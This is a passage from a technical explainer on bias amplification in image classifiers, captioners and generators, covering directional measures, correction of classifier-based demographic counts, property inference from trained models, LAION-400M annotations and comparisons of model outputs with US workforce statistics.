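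Leino and colleagues later described the 78% and 44% as shares of all the pictures that the model classified as basketball, but the original paper doesn't report those shares. It shows that the label was harder to change when a Black person was in the picture, which is weaker than showing that the model applied the label more often. Stock and Cisse's only evidence about which labels the model applied comes from some pairs of similar internet photos that differed mainly in the people's skin colour. In these pairs, the model labelled every photo of a Black person "basketball" and gave the others different labels.

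Stock and Cisse did not establish the cause, but they suggest that Black people were rarer in ImageNet's other categories. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose that of 1,000 basketball pictures, 530 show a Black person and 550 a white person (some show both), while the rest of the dataset has 5,000 pictures with Black people and 100,000 with white people. Then 9.6% of all pictures with a Black person are basketball pictures (530 of 5,530), compared with 0.5% of those with a white person (550 of 100,550). Dark skin would be a strong clue to basketball, but someone who checked each category separately would miss this because the basketball category is balanced.

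### Which way the influence runs

Zhao and colleagues' measure counts how often a gender and a label occur together in the output. It can't tell whether the person's gender affected the label or the label affected the guess about gender. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, separated the two by holding one of them at its true value:

- from group to label: P(model predicts the label | true group) − P(label | true group)
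- from label to group: P(model predicts the group | true label) − P(group | true label)

A positive result counts as amplification if the group and the label tend to occur together in the data, and a negative result counts if they tend not to.

Men made up 70% of the people in COCO's keyboard pictures but 83% in the model's output. The fault lay in how the model guessed gender, because it guessed "man" for 78% of the people in the keyboard pictures. It wasn't adding keyboards to pictures of men, since it found a keyboard in only 0.20% of those pictures when 0.32% contained one. Retraining it to recognise keyboards would therefore have been a waste of effort.

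Wang and Russakovsky also found that the older measure could get the sign wrong. Men were 56% of the people in pictures with ovens, so the measure treated ovens as a male object. But COCO has about 2.5 times as many men as women, so 56% is a low share. When the model cut the men's share by 10 points, the measure recorded a reduction in bias, although the model had strengthened the link between women and ovens.

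They found that the model guessed "man" for 75.6% of the people, compared with a true share of 71.2%. Moving the cut-off until the shares matched reduced the older measure's average amplification from 0.040 to 0.001, whereas Zhao and colleagues' constraints had only reduced it to 0.021. Most of the average amplification therefore seems to have come from the step that turns a score into an answer. This doesn't prove that each object's skew had disappeared, because large amplifications in opposite directions can still average out to nearly zero.

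A model that never predicts gender can't amplify skew from label to group. The hospital model described earlier only tags jobs, so all of its skew is from group to label.

These measures all use the data as the standard, so a model that copied a prejudiced annotator perfectly would score zero. Their scores can also vary by chance. When Wang and Russakovsky trained the same networks five times, accuracy barely changed, but fairness measures often fluctuated widely. A single training run may therefore be weak evidence of whether one design amplifies bias more than another.

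### Model size, data and training time

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) tested such design choices under tightly controlled conditions in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. They sorted pictures of everyday objects and animals into two arbitrary classes and inverted some of the pictures, like photographic negatives. The inverted pictures formed one "group" and the rest formed the other. The researchers could set the exact skew of the data by inverting more pictures in one class than in the other. They averaged most results over 20 trained networks.

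When the groups and classes were unrelated, the data had no skew for the networks to amplify. Amplification generally grew as the data became more skewed, until the skew was nearly complete and left no room for more.

Accuracy rose steadily with network size, but amplification was high in the smallest networks, fell as they grew, and rose again in the largest. Hall and colleagues suspect that small networks rely on the inversion because it is easier to detect than the content of the picture, while large ones can learn both and use the inversion to become more confident. The setting that minimised amplification differed slightly from the one that maximised accuracy, so a developer may have to choose between them.

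Once the dataset was reasonably large, more training data reduced amplification. Very small datasets also produced little amplification, probably because the networks memorised chance patterns in the sample instead of learning the skew. Amplification was strongest early in training, when the networks had learned to detect inversion but little else. A developer who stops training early to save money could therefore end up with a more skewed model.

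In a final experiment, the team blended two pictures, one that determined the class and one that determined the group. The networks amplified the skew mainly when the group picture was more visible. If the same is true for pictures of people, the risk of amplification is greatest where gender or skin colour is obvious and the job is hard to make out. The result may not apply as neatly to people, because an inverted picture is a much clearer signal than a person's gender.

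### Amplification in newer models

The models in these studies chose from fixed lists, but many current models write sentences. In *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025) adapted the two directions to captions. They blanked out the gender words in each caption, as in "A [blank] with a guitar", and trained a second model to guess the person's gender from the rest. The better it guessed, the more the captions linked objects with gender. They also blanked out the object words and had a model guess those, then compared human captions with captions from 13 models. A score above zero means a model's captions were more skewed than the human ones.

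All 13 models scored below zero from gender to object. From object to gender, eight scored above zero, meaning they relied on objects to guess gender more than the people who wrote the captions had. All eight were among the ten models trained on those captions. The three models trained on other data, including the chatbot-style LLaVA, scored below zero in both directions, but their scores don't show whether they amplified the skew in their own training data.

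When Nair and colleagues covered up the people in the pictures, the object-to-gender score of one model, BLIP, rose from 0.10 to 0.33. Wang and Russakovsky had found the same effect in an older classifier. These models rely more on the surroundings when a picture reveals less about the person.

Models don't always pick the gender that is more common in a job. Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested four openly available models that answer questions about images, using 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations, all with faceless or obscured figures. When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned gender. When asked to guess "male" or "female", all four mostly answered "male", even for jobs that women dominate. Women are 92% of US hairdressers, but the models answered "male" for 88% to 97% of the hairdresser pictures.

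A model that had learned the workforce's base rates and returned the most likely answer would answer "female" for the nine of the 15 occupations in which women are the majority. No model mostly answered "female" for more than three of those nine, and all four answered "female" more often for pilots, 7% of whom are women, than for hairdressers.

A different base rate, the share of men among all the people in the training pictures, could affect the labels. If most of those people are men, "male" is the safest answer for any obscured figure. Marin-Llobet and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the pattern also appears in occupations where men don't dominate the training material. But they didn't count the people in that material, so the question remains open. An overall tendency to answer "male" also wouldn't explain the difference between pilots and hairdressers, which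 may come from clothing, pose or some other detail of the generated pictures.

The models' internal representations suggest that they contained some of the missing information. For hairdressers and florists, the association with female words was strong in the middle layers but faded before the output, while male associations for other jobs lasted to the end. One model showed a milder version of this pattern before its makers trained it to follow instructions, so instruction training probably didn't create the pattern. When the researchers gave the model only job names, without pictures, the female associations grew stronger towards the output.

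The forced question is an artificial test, since a person who describes an obscured figure can leave gender out. The pictures were also artificial, although real photos of construction workers and nurses gave similar results. Marin-Llobet and colleagues compared the answers with the workforce instead of the training data, so they measured a skew but not, strictly speaking, its amplification. Researchers have compared outputs with training data for some image generators whose training data is open.

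## Working back from the labels to the dataset

Someone who has a collection of pictures can run a classifier over them and count how many people it labels as women. If they have only a finished model, they have to guess who was in the training data from the model's output. These are different inferences, though people sometimes treat them as the same kind of evidence. The count has to be corrected for the classifier's mistakes, which is simple arithmetic if the error rates are known. Guessing from a model's output is much harder, because the model can exaggerate the skews in its data and because its output depends on much else besides who was in the pictures.

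### Correcting a count

Suppose a classifier labels 35.5% of the people in a photo collection "woman", and that everyone in it is either a woman or a man. The calculation uses four quantities:

- p is the true share of women, which is unknown.
- q is the share of people whom the classifier labels "woman", here 0.355.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of the women whom the classifier labels "woman".
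- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of the men whom it labels "woman".

The "woman" labels include correct ones, which make up TPR·p of the collection, and mistaken ones on men, which make up FPR·(1 − p). Adding them gives:

q = TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p)

Moving the terms with p to one side gives q − FPR = (TPR − FPR)·p, and so:

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If the rates are 0.95 and 0.10, p is 0.255 ÷ 0.85, or 30%. If they are 0.70 and 0.05, p is 0.305 ÷ 0.65, or 47%. The same count therefore fits both a collection in which 30% of the people are women and one in which 47% are, so a published count is of little use without the error rates.

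The divisor, TPR − FPR, measures how well the classifier separates women from men. When it is 0.85, an error of one point in q becomes an error of 1.2 points in p. A classifier that labels 55% of women and 45% of men as "woman" has a divisor of 0.10, so the same error becomes ten points in p. If the two rates are equal, the labels contain no information about gender and the formula divides by zero.

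Small groups are especially hard to count. Suppose a classifier assigns 5% of people to a group and correctly labels 90% of the group's true members. The group's true share is 3.4% if the classifier also wrongly assigns 2% of everyone else to it, but only 1.2% if it wrongly assigns 4%.

With more than two groups, the rates form a table called a confusion matrix, which gives the rate at which members of each group receive each label. There is then one equation for every label:

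share of people with label j = sum over all groups i of (rate at which group i gets label j × true share of group i)

Solving the equations together gives the true shares, unless the classifier labels some groups in exactly the same proportions. If it can't distinguish East Asian from Southeast Asian faces at all, we may be able to work out the two groups' combined share from the labels, but not each group's share.

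### When the error rates don't carry over

People usually measure the error rates on a different set of pictures that already has correct labels. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, state the assumption that justifies this. Under "label shift", the share of each category may differ between the two sets, but the members of a category look the same in both. In medical diagnosis, the case they had in mind, more patients have flu during an epidemic, but flu still causes the same symptoms, so a test's error rates stay the same.

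Lipton and his co-authors proved that under this assumption the estimate approaches the true shares as the data grows. This holds even if the classifier is biased or inaccurate, as long as the equations have a single solution. In practice the sample is limited, and *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns that solving the equations can magnify slight errors in the confusion matrix, as the small divisor did above.

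Another family of methods, which *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) compares with this one, uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its final labels. These methods start with a guess at the share of women, adjust each picture's probability to fit that guess, and average the adjusted probabilities to get a new share. They repeat the last two steps until the share stops changing. *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (2023) points out that this requires a well-calibrated classifier. For example, about 70% of the pictures it gives a 70% chance of showing a woman must actually show one.

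Photos of people can easily violate the label-shift assumption. An auditor might find that a classifier labels 95% of women and 10% of men "woman" in studio portraits, then use those rates to correct its counts for a collection of blurred snapshots, where the actual rates are 70% and 5%. If women make up 47% of the people in the snapshots, the classifier will label about 35.5% of all the people "woman", and the correction will lower that to 30%, further from the true share. Because 30% is plausible, the auditor could not detect the mistake from the result alone. The safest remedy is to label a random sample of the snapshots by hand and take the error rates from that.

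### Guessing the training data from a model

Outsiders usually can't run a classifier over a company's training data, because they don't have it. Distribution inference, also called property inference, tries to estimate the make-up of the data from the model. Investigators train "shadow models" on datasets whose make-up they choose, such as 20% women for some and 50% for others, and check which of them the company's model resembles. If the shadow models distort their data in the same way as the company's model, the comparison accounts for the distortion even if the investigators don't understand it.

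Most researchers in this field treat the technique as an attack on confidentiality. A hospital, for example, may not want its chatbot to reveal how many of its patients have HIV. But *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (Suri and Evans, 2021) mentions that the technique can also reveal bias in a model's training dataset, which an auditor would want to know about.

Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, tried to tell whether women made up 50% or 20% of the people in the training data of a smile detector. The photos came from CelebA, the dataset of celebrity faces. The team trained 50 shadow models on each mixture, ran the same photos through all of them and through the target model, and measured how far each shadow model's predictions were from the target's:

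difference between shadow model N and target M = average over the photos of Σ N(label) × log(N(label) ÷ M(label))

Here N(label) is the probability that N assigns to a label, and the sum runs over all labels. The team then formed pairs of shadow models, one from each mixture, and each pair counted as one vote for the mixture whose model was closer to the target. Although a smile detector doesn't label gender, the overall vote was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

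This isn't much information, because 50% and 20% are far apart. The team calculated that about two random records from the training data would distinguish them equally well.

The attack's accuracy also depends on the attacker's shadow models and access to the target's output. When Suri and colleagues compared a 50% share of women with a range of other shares, the method was right 85.3% of the time on average. Accuracy fell to 73.9% with five shadow models per mixture instead of 50, to 77.8% when the target returned only a label without probabilities, and to 71.0% when the attacker built the shadow models on a pre-trained network but the target had learned from scratch. In every case, the attacker had different photos from the same source as the training data.

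The predictions must also depend on the trait. Wavy hair has almost no correlation with an open mouth. The team tried to tell whether 50% or 20% of the people in an open-mouth detector's training data had wavy hair. Comparing predictions gave the right answer only 56.8% of the time, while an older method that uses the network's internal weights was right 92.0% of the time. A model's weights can therefore contain information about its training data that its labels hardly reveal.

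An auditor would normally want an estimate of the share rather than a choice between two candidates. Suri and Evans trained a program to estimate the share from a model's weights, using shadow models whose training datasets had a range of known shares.

| Target model | Share to estimate | Typical error | Equivalent sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile detector, celebrity photos | Women | 17 points | 11 records |
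| Gender classifier, celebrity photos | Young people | 22 points | 5 records |
| Income predictor, census data | Women | 23 points | 9 records |
| Income predictor, census data | White people | 30 points | 6 records |
| Age predictor, X-rays of hands | Women | 3 points | 269 records |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared error. The last column gives the number of random training records that would allow an equally good estimate, which Suri and Evans calculated as share × (1 − share) ÷ squared error and averaged over the shares they tested. Someone who guessed 50% every time would have a typical error of about 32 points in the first four rows, so the estimate for race was barely better than guessing. The X-ray estimate would be good enough for most audits. Suri and colleagues later found that the amount of leakage varies unpredictably between datasets, so an auditor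 can't assume that a new model will leak as much as the X-ray one.

Some older accuracy figures were also too high. Ganju and colleagues had reported 97% accuracy in telling whether 38% or 65% of the people in a census dataset were women. Suri and Evans closely reproduced this figure with the original design. They then made sure that the attacker and the target shared no records, and that the datasets with 38% and 65% women had the same size and label proportions. Accuracy fell to 62%. The original attack had apparently detected some other difference between the datasets.

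### Counting what a model generates

If a model generates text or images, one can also have it produce many examples and count the people in them. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models they had fine-tuned (trained further) on doctor-patient conversations. They gave each model three prompts styled as medical chat and generated 2,000 texts per prompt. They then had GPT-4o label the patients' gender and used the share of women as their estimate for the fine-tuning data.

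The method worked well when the model Llama-1 was trained to reproduce entire conversations, with an average error of about 2.6 points. When it was trained to produce only the doctors' answers, the error was 17.5 points. Patients reveal their gender mostly in their own messages, which the second version was not trained to write.

The count seems to have reflected Llama-1's original training data far more than the fine-tuning conversations. The largest error came from fine-tuning data in which 30% of the patients were women. The estimate was off by 36.5 points, so it must have been about 67%. Before any fine-tuning, the same model had produced women 64.2% of the time.

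Asking the models directly gave poor estimates. When the true share was 30% or 70%, Llama-1's answers were off by 19 to 23 points, about as bad as answering 50% every time. Huang and colleagues reduced the error for the doctors'-answers version to about 9 points by using shadow models and word frequencies. Words such as "ovaries" were more frequent when the data contained more women. But this method assumes that the attacker knows how the developer fine-tuned the model and has a set of similar conversations.

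A developer can also change a model's output without changing the dataset. In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) gave such models extra training that rewarded them for generating female and male patients equally often. For the models that had learned whole conversations, this raised the simple count's error from 3.5 points to between 14 and 17, slightly worse than always guessing 50%. The word-frequency method was more accurate, with errors of 7 to 8 points, so traces of the original data remained.

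The researchers acknowledge that developers could use this method to hide demographic bias in training data. An honest attempt to balance a model's output would hide it in much the same way. If a company has trained an image generator to draw equal numbers of female and male doctors, the equal numbers are evidence of the company's target but provide almost no information about the dataset. Shadow models could in principle reveal more, but an outsider would need to train dozens of models similar to the company's, on similar data, which is hardly realistic for the largest commercial models.

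### Stable Diffusion and the wording of captions

When a model's training data is public, researchers can check how closely the model's output follows it. The image generator Stable Diffusion learned from LAION, a public collection of pictures and captions from the web. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) compared Stable Diffusion's pictures with LAION's for 62 occupations.

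For each occupation, they took 500 training pictures whose captions mentioned it. They also generated 500 pictures from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches a picture, classified the faces as male or female, and the researchers discarded the pictures about which it was unsure. They then calculated:

amplification = |women's share of generated pictures − 50| − |women's share of training pictures − 50|

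The average was 12.57 points, so the model seemed to exaggerate the skews in its data considerably.

The study's main example is engineers. Women were 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but only 10% in the generated ones, an apparent amplification of 15 percentage points. However, many captions specify the person's gender, as in "female engineer", while the prompts never do. Women made up 40% of the engineers whose captions specified gender and 10% of those whose captions didn't. When the comparison included only captions that, like the prompts, had no gender words, the amplification disappeared.

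People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Among the training pictures of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women specified gender, compared with 30% for men. Including captions that specify gender raises the share of women in the training pictures, which makes the model look worse by comparison.

Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with captions that were more and more like the prompts:

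| Training captions included | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Random captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 points |
| The same, without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 points |
| Most similar captions, without gender words | 4.35 points |

Choosing similar captions also removes differences in meaning. A random caption with the word "president" might refer to someone who runs a business association or a basketball team, but Stable Diffusion usually generated images of a country's leader.

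As a final test, the team used the training captions as prompts, and the average amplification was only 0.68 points. That figure includes captions that specify gender, for which the model almost always produced the gender specified. Without those captions, the average was 2.05 points.

The wording of captions explains most of the apparent amplification, but perhaps not all of it. The 4.35 points are an average across four prompts, ranging from 1.11 for the one asking for a face to 8.72 for the one asking for a "portrait photo". The team also left out occupations in which the majority changed from one gender to the other between the data and the output, so the averages omit some of the biggest differences between the two. Stable Diffusion also processes prompts with part of CLIP, whose own training data isn't public and may have added a skew that nobody can check.

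The engineer example shows that a model's output can be a poor guide to its dataset. Someone who saw 10% women in the output and concluded that 10% of the engineers in the dataset were women would be wrong by 15 points, even though the model had copied the relevant captions accurately. The inference also depends on the prompt. Stable Diffusion drew mostly men for "a portrait photo of an attorney" and mostly women for "a photo of an attorney at work", so the same model would support opposite conclusions about the attorneys in its data. Users still see the skew, because they tend to write short prompts without gender words and get nine male engineers for every female one.

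### Two hundred million people in LAION-400M

Seshadri and colleagues examined samples for a few dozen occupations. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* describes an attempt to label every recognisable person in an entire web dataset. LAION-400M is an earlier LAION collection of about 400 million pictures with captions, of which the researchers recovered 376 million. They proceeded in four steps:

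1. An object detector drew about 277 million boxes around people. The team discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. This left about 200 million boxes in 108 million pictures.
2. Three models that can answer questions about pictures labelled the people in 3 million boxes as "male", "female", "mixed" or "unclear". The team selected 100,000 boxes, nearly all with unanimous labels, and used most of them to train a smaller gender classifier.
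3. For ethnicity, the team searched the captions for country names and related words. The same three models labelled 7 million boxes from those pictures, and the team kept a box only if all three agreed with each other and with the caption. A second classifier learned seven ethnic categories from these boxes, plus "unclear".
4. The two classifiers labelled all 200 million boxes.

The gender classifier was right about 97% of the time on its own test pictures, 95% on one outside dataset and 90% on another. The team attributes the 90% result to faulty human labels in that dataset, and several other models did disagree with those labels at a similar rate.

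The 97% figure is probably too high for LAION-400M as a whole. The test pictures came from the same selection as the training pictures, and the three labelling models had agreed on only 73% of the 3 million boxes, so the test left out most of the ambiguous boxes. Error rates from clear pictures may not apply to ambiguous ones, just as the rates from studio portraits didn't apply to the snapshots.

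A check of 648 pictures by two annotators is more reassuring. The classifier never confused men with women, though it sometimes used clothing to assign a gender where the annotators answered "unclear". Ethnicity was harder. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It averaged 0.638 between the classifier and the annotators and 0.654 between the annotators themselves, so the classifier did about as well as another person would have.

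The classifiers labelled 42% of the boxes male and 35% female, with the rest mixed or unclear. Women were therefore about 45% of the people with a clear gender label. White people appeared in about 28% of the boxes, roughly four times as many as Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes had no clear ethnicity.

The true share of White people is probably higher than this raw share, because in tests the classifier wrongly labeled White people "unclear" more often than it did people in other groups. It may have undercounted Black people too, because its scores for "Black" and "unclear" tended to rise together.

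### Crime words in the captions

The team also looked for captions that contained any of 63 words related to crime, and compared each group's share of those pictures with its share of the whole dataset:

relative change = share among pictures with crime words ÷ overall share − 1

| Group | Relative change |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
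| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

People the classifier labelled Middle Eastern were thus about three times as common in these pictures as in the dataset overall. Their captions were also the most likely to be negative in tone.

A caption could be counted in these figures without accusing the person pictured of a crime. The list includes "arrest", "assassin", "battery" and "warrant", and a caption with one of these words might describe a police officer, a victim or an actor. A word count doesn't separate these people from those accused of crimes. But a model that learns from pairs of pictures and captions may not separate them either, in which case it could learn to associate a group with crime from pictures of crime victims in that group.

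### What a 60–70% fit means

The researchers then tested whether such counts predict the skews of models trained on this kind of data. They used 2,617 words for social roles and traits, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", that each appeared in at least 100 captions. For each word, they took the pictures captioned with it that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women.

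They compared this share with the skew of several CLIP models trained on LAION-400M. CLIP converts words and pictures into lists of numbers, and the more similar the lists, the better the match. The skew for a word is:

(average similarity to pictures of women − average similarity to pictures of men) ÷ standard deviation of all the similarities

For two versions of Stable Diffusion, the team aimed to generate 100 usable pictures for each word and calculated the share that showed women.

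Finally, the team fitted a straight line that predicts a model's skew for each word from the share of women in the data. R² is the fraction of the variation between words that the line accounts for. For CLIP, it was 0.57, 0.64 or 0.71 on the larger list of words, depending on which pictures of women and men the team used. For Stable Diffusion, it was about 0.64. The team's summary is that a linear fit predicts 60–70% of the models' gender bias.

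That is a strong relationship for such a simple count, and good evidence that the composition of the data matters. But R² only measures how closely the differences between words in the output follow those in the data, so it doesn't show that the data caused 60–70% of the skew in any particular label. If a generator drew women 20 points less often than they appeared in the data for every word, R² would be 1, even though the model had added a large skew. Stable Diffusion's results partly resemble this, because many words that appeared mostly with women in the data still produced mostly men.

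An R² of 0.64 also allows only a rough estimate of a word's share of women in the data from the model's output. The typical error is 60% of the standard deviation between words, since √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6. If the share of women in the data varied between words with a standard deviation of 25 points, an estimate based on the model's output would typically be off by 15 points. The same 60% applies when predicting the output from the data. An outsider couldn't estimate the share of women this way for a closed model, because fitting the line requires the data.

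Some of the remaining 30–40% may be measurement error and some may come from indirect associations, so the models didn't necessarily add it. If "nurse" often appears with "caring", and "caring" often appears with women, a model could associate nurses with women more strongly than a direct count would suggest. Replacing the straight line with a curve raised R² by only one to three points, so the shape of the line explains little of the gap.

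The relationship may also not hold for narrower sets of words. Among 59 crime words and 42 personality traits, the correlation between the dataset's skew and CLIP's was positive but low. Stable Diffusion was trained on a later and larger LAION collection, so the researchers had to assume that the words and people occurred in similar proportions in that collection. They didn't retrain any model on altered data, so their results can't be used to predict how much a given change in the dataset would change the labels.

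When the team tried the same analysis for ethnicity, the results were inconclusive, because too few of the pictures captioned with the words showed people who weren't White. If a group makes up 2% of the people in a dataset, a word with 100 pictures will have about two of that group, and one picture more or less changes the group's share by half. Classifier errors add to the problem. If the classifier recognises 90% of that group's members but also assigns 2% of everyone else to it, more than half of the people with that label belong to other groups. The inconclusive results are therefore not evidence that models acquire ethnic skews in some other way. The researchers suggest testing this on datasets in which they rebalance the groups.

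## Whether skewed labels match the real workforce

Models are often good at ranking jobs from the most male to the most female, but they are often wrong about the share of women in a particular job. Researchers can check this because governments count who does each job. The comparison tests a common defence of skewed labels, which is that a model only mirrors society when it labels most nurses as women, because most nurses are women. Whether the defence holds depends on whether mirroring society means matching the ranking of jobs or the share of women in each one.

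### Fifty occupation words

The strongest evidence that skewed labels match the real workforce comes from text. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) measured how closely 50 occupation words were associated with women in a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers. A program called GloVe computed 300 numbers per word from 840 billion words of web text, so that words with similar neighbours had similar lists.

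One can treat each list as an arrow and measure the similarity of two words by the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The team compared each occupation with eight female words, such as "she" and "daughter", and eight male words, such as "he" and "son":

association = (average similarity to the female words − average similarity to the male words) ÷ standard deviation of the similarities to all 16 words

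They then compared these scores with the percentage of women in each occupation in the US labour statistics for 2015 and found a correlation of 0.90. A correlation of 1 would mean that all 50 occupations lay on one rising straight line, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship. The same method predicted the percentage of women among people with names such as Kelly and Jesse, with a correlation of 0.84.

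Nobody had given the program any employment figures, so ordinary text evidently contains a lot of information about who does which job. However, the 50 words don't cover every occupation. The embedding contained only single words, so the team shortened titles such as "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and dropped occupations that they couldn't shorten. Also, not every association in the embedding is a fact about the world. European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were, and no labour statistic could confirm that association.

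### A century of text

Gender associations in text have also changed with the workforce over time. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, compared embeddings of text from each decade between 1910 and 1990 with US census figures. They scored each occupation by how close its word lay to the average of the female words compared with the average of the male words. In every decade, the score correlated with women's share of the occupation, and a given score corresponded to roughly the same share each time. Between the 1950s and the 1990s, the occupations moved closer to the female words on average, as more women took these jobs.

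In an embedding of Google News, women's share of an occupation accounted for 46% of the variation in the scores. The figure was 81% (0.90²) in the earlier study by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, which used different occupations and a different score.

Garg and colleagues also compared the embedding with ratings, collected by other researchers, of how strongly crowd workers associated each occupation with men or women. For the occupations with both kinds of data, these ratings accounted for 66% of the variation in the embedding's scores, and the workforce figures accounted for 41%. When both were included in one calculation, the ratings still predicted the scores, but the workforce figures added nothing detectable. The embedding therefore seems to reflect what people believe about a job more than who does it. Those beliefs are partly shaped by the actual workforce, which is probably why the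 workforce figures fit as well as they do.

### How a high correlation can go with wrong shares

Suppose that women hold 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the positions in five jobs, and that three invented models depict them like this:

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 | Job 4 | Job 5 | Correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real share of women | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | | |
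| Model A | 5% | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% | 1.00 | 25 points |
| Model B | 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% | 0.98 | 12 points |
| Model C | 25% | 20% | 55% | 60% | 85% | 0.94 | 9 points |

Model A halves the share of women in every job. Its shares correlate perfectly with the real ones, but it depicts men as the majority in all five jobs. Model B matches the overall average but exaggerates the majority in each uneven job. Model C puts the first two jobs in the wrong order and has the lowest correlation, but its shares are closest to the real ones.

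A correlation, like the R² values for LAION-400M, doesn't show whether there is an overall skew towards men. Such a skew is also hard to measure in the embedding studies, because an association score isn't a percentage. Converting it into one requires fitting a line to the workforce figures, which removes any overall skew. Models that draw or describe people are easier to check because researchers can count the men and women in the output.

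### Image generators

Real image generators show the same combination of a high correlation and wrong shares. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* describes a test by Aymara, the company behind the evaluation tool that the study used. Thirteen commercial models each received 75 prompts for a person at work, none of which mentioned gender, and produced 965 pictures. Across the jobs, the share of men in the pictures had a correlation of 0.87 with the share of men in the US workforce. The averages were much further apart than that figure suggests:

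| Kind of job | Men in the US workforce | Men in the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 81% | 93% |
| Without a strong stereotype | 50% | 68% |
| Stereotypically female | 17% | 22.5% |

The pictures showed too many men in every group, and most of all in the balanced jobs, where a stereotype could least explain it. The paper's text describes the last difference as a shortage of men, but its percentages show a surplus, small enough to be due to chance. The correlation was much lower within each group, between 0.39 and 0.55, so much of the overall 0.87 comes from the difference between clearly male and clearly female jobs.

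The study compared how far each model and the real workforce were from an even gender split in the stereotyped jobs. Eleven models exaggerated the workforce's skew and two reduced it. Runway's Gen-4 exaggerated it most, by 44%, although men made up 47% of all its pictures. It drew men for 96% of the male-stereotyped jobs and 4% of the female-stereotyped ones. Amazon's Nova Canvas reduced the skew by 59% and received the best fairness score, which treats equal shares as the ideal.

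Nova Canvas, however, was no closer to the real workforce than Gen-4. It was off by 17 points in the male jobs and 20 in the female jobs, while Gen-4 was off by 15 and 13. These figures are rough because each model drew only about 25 pictures per group. The workforce figures are also rough, because the study asked four language models to look them up and took the median of their answers.

Gupta and Brown studied 8,000 pictures from four versions of Stable Diffusion and found that the majority gender was reversed in some jobs. Women are 82% of US social workers but were 22% of those drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1. (The paper reports a gap of 62 points, though its percentages give 60.) Women were also 17% of the teachers drawn by that version, compared with 74% in the workforce. Across the ten jobs in the study that women have historically dominated, 57.6% of the pictures showed men.

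The four models seem to partly reflect which jobs have more women, but with a strong general tilt towards men, like Model A in the example. If they only exaggerated the workforce, they would have drawn more than 82% of their social workers as women. The newest, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, drew about 55% of its social workers as women, but it got worse on pilots. Women are 9% of US pilots but were 2% of the pilots it drew, compared with 12% to 20% in the older versions. With 100 pictures per job and version, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, far too small to explain the result for social workers. All four versions date from 2022 to 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the best image generators of 2026.

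Twenty jobs could be an unlucky choice. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, used all 575 occupations on the US government's list, with 200 pictures per occupation from each of five openly available models. The government publishes women's share for 365 of these occupations. Men are the majority in 187 and women in the other 178. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

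| Model | Male-majority jobs drawn as more male (of 187) | Female-majority jobs drawn as more female (of 178) |
|---|---|---|
| Flux | 161 | 108 |
| Flux-Schnell | 165 | 113 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 159 | 94 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 148 | 75 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 153 | 73 |

All five models usually exaggerated the male majorities. They exaggerated some female majorities and reduced others, and the two medium-sized models reduced them more often than they exaggerated them. The table counts a one-point change the same as a forty-point change, so it shows the direction of the errors but not their size.

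Dentistry shows how a skew can carry over from one job to related jobs. More than 90% of US dental hygienists and dental assistants are women, but only about 40% of dentists are. Three of the five models still drew women in at least 70% of their pictures of dentists.

Girrbach and colleagues also tested activities, places and objects. Only about 3% of the people in pictures of lawn-mowing, for example, were women. The researchers had no official figures to compare these results with. About one in nine of their 3,217 prompts had a matching workforce share, so nobody can say how accurate the skew is for most of what such models depict.

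### A million and a half invented workers

Language models can produce much more uniform output than image generators. For *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 US occupations from GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. The profiles included a name, gender, ethnicity and salary. The team made each request in a separate conversation so that a model couldn't balance one answer against another.

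In a typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender, while GPT-4 did so for 99% of workers and Gemini for 89%. These models seem to have put the probability of "male" close to 100% or close to zero. At ordinary settings, a language model chooses words at random according to their estimated probabilities, so a model that gave "male" a probability of 64% for chemists would make roughly 64% of its invented chemists men. A classifier can produce the same uniformity from more moderate estimates because it has to return its most likely label.

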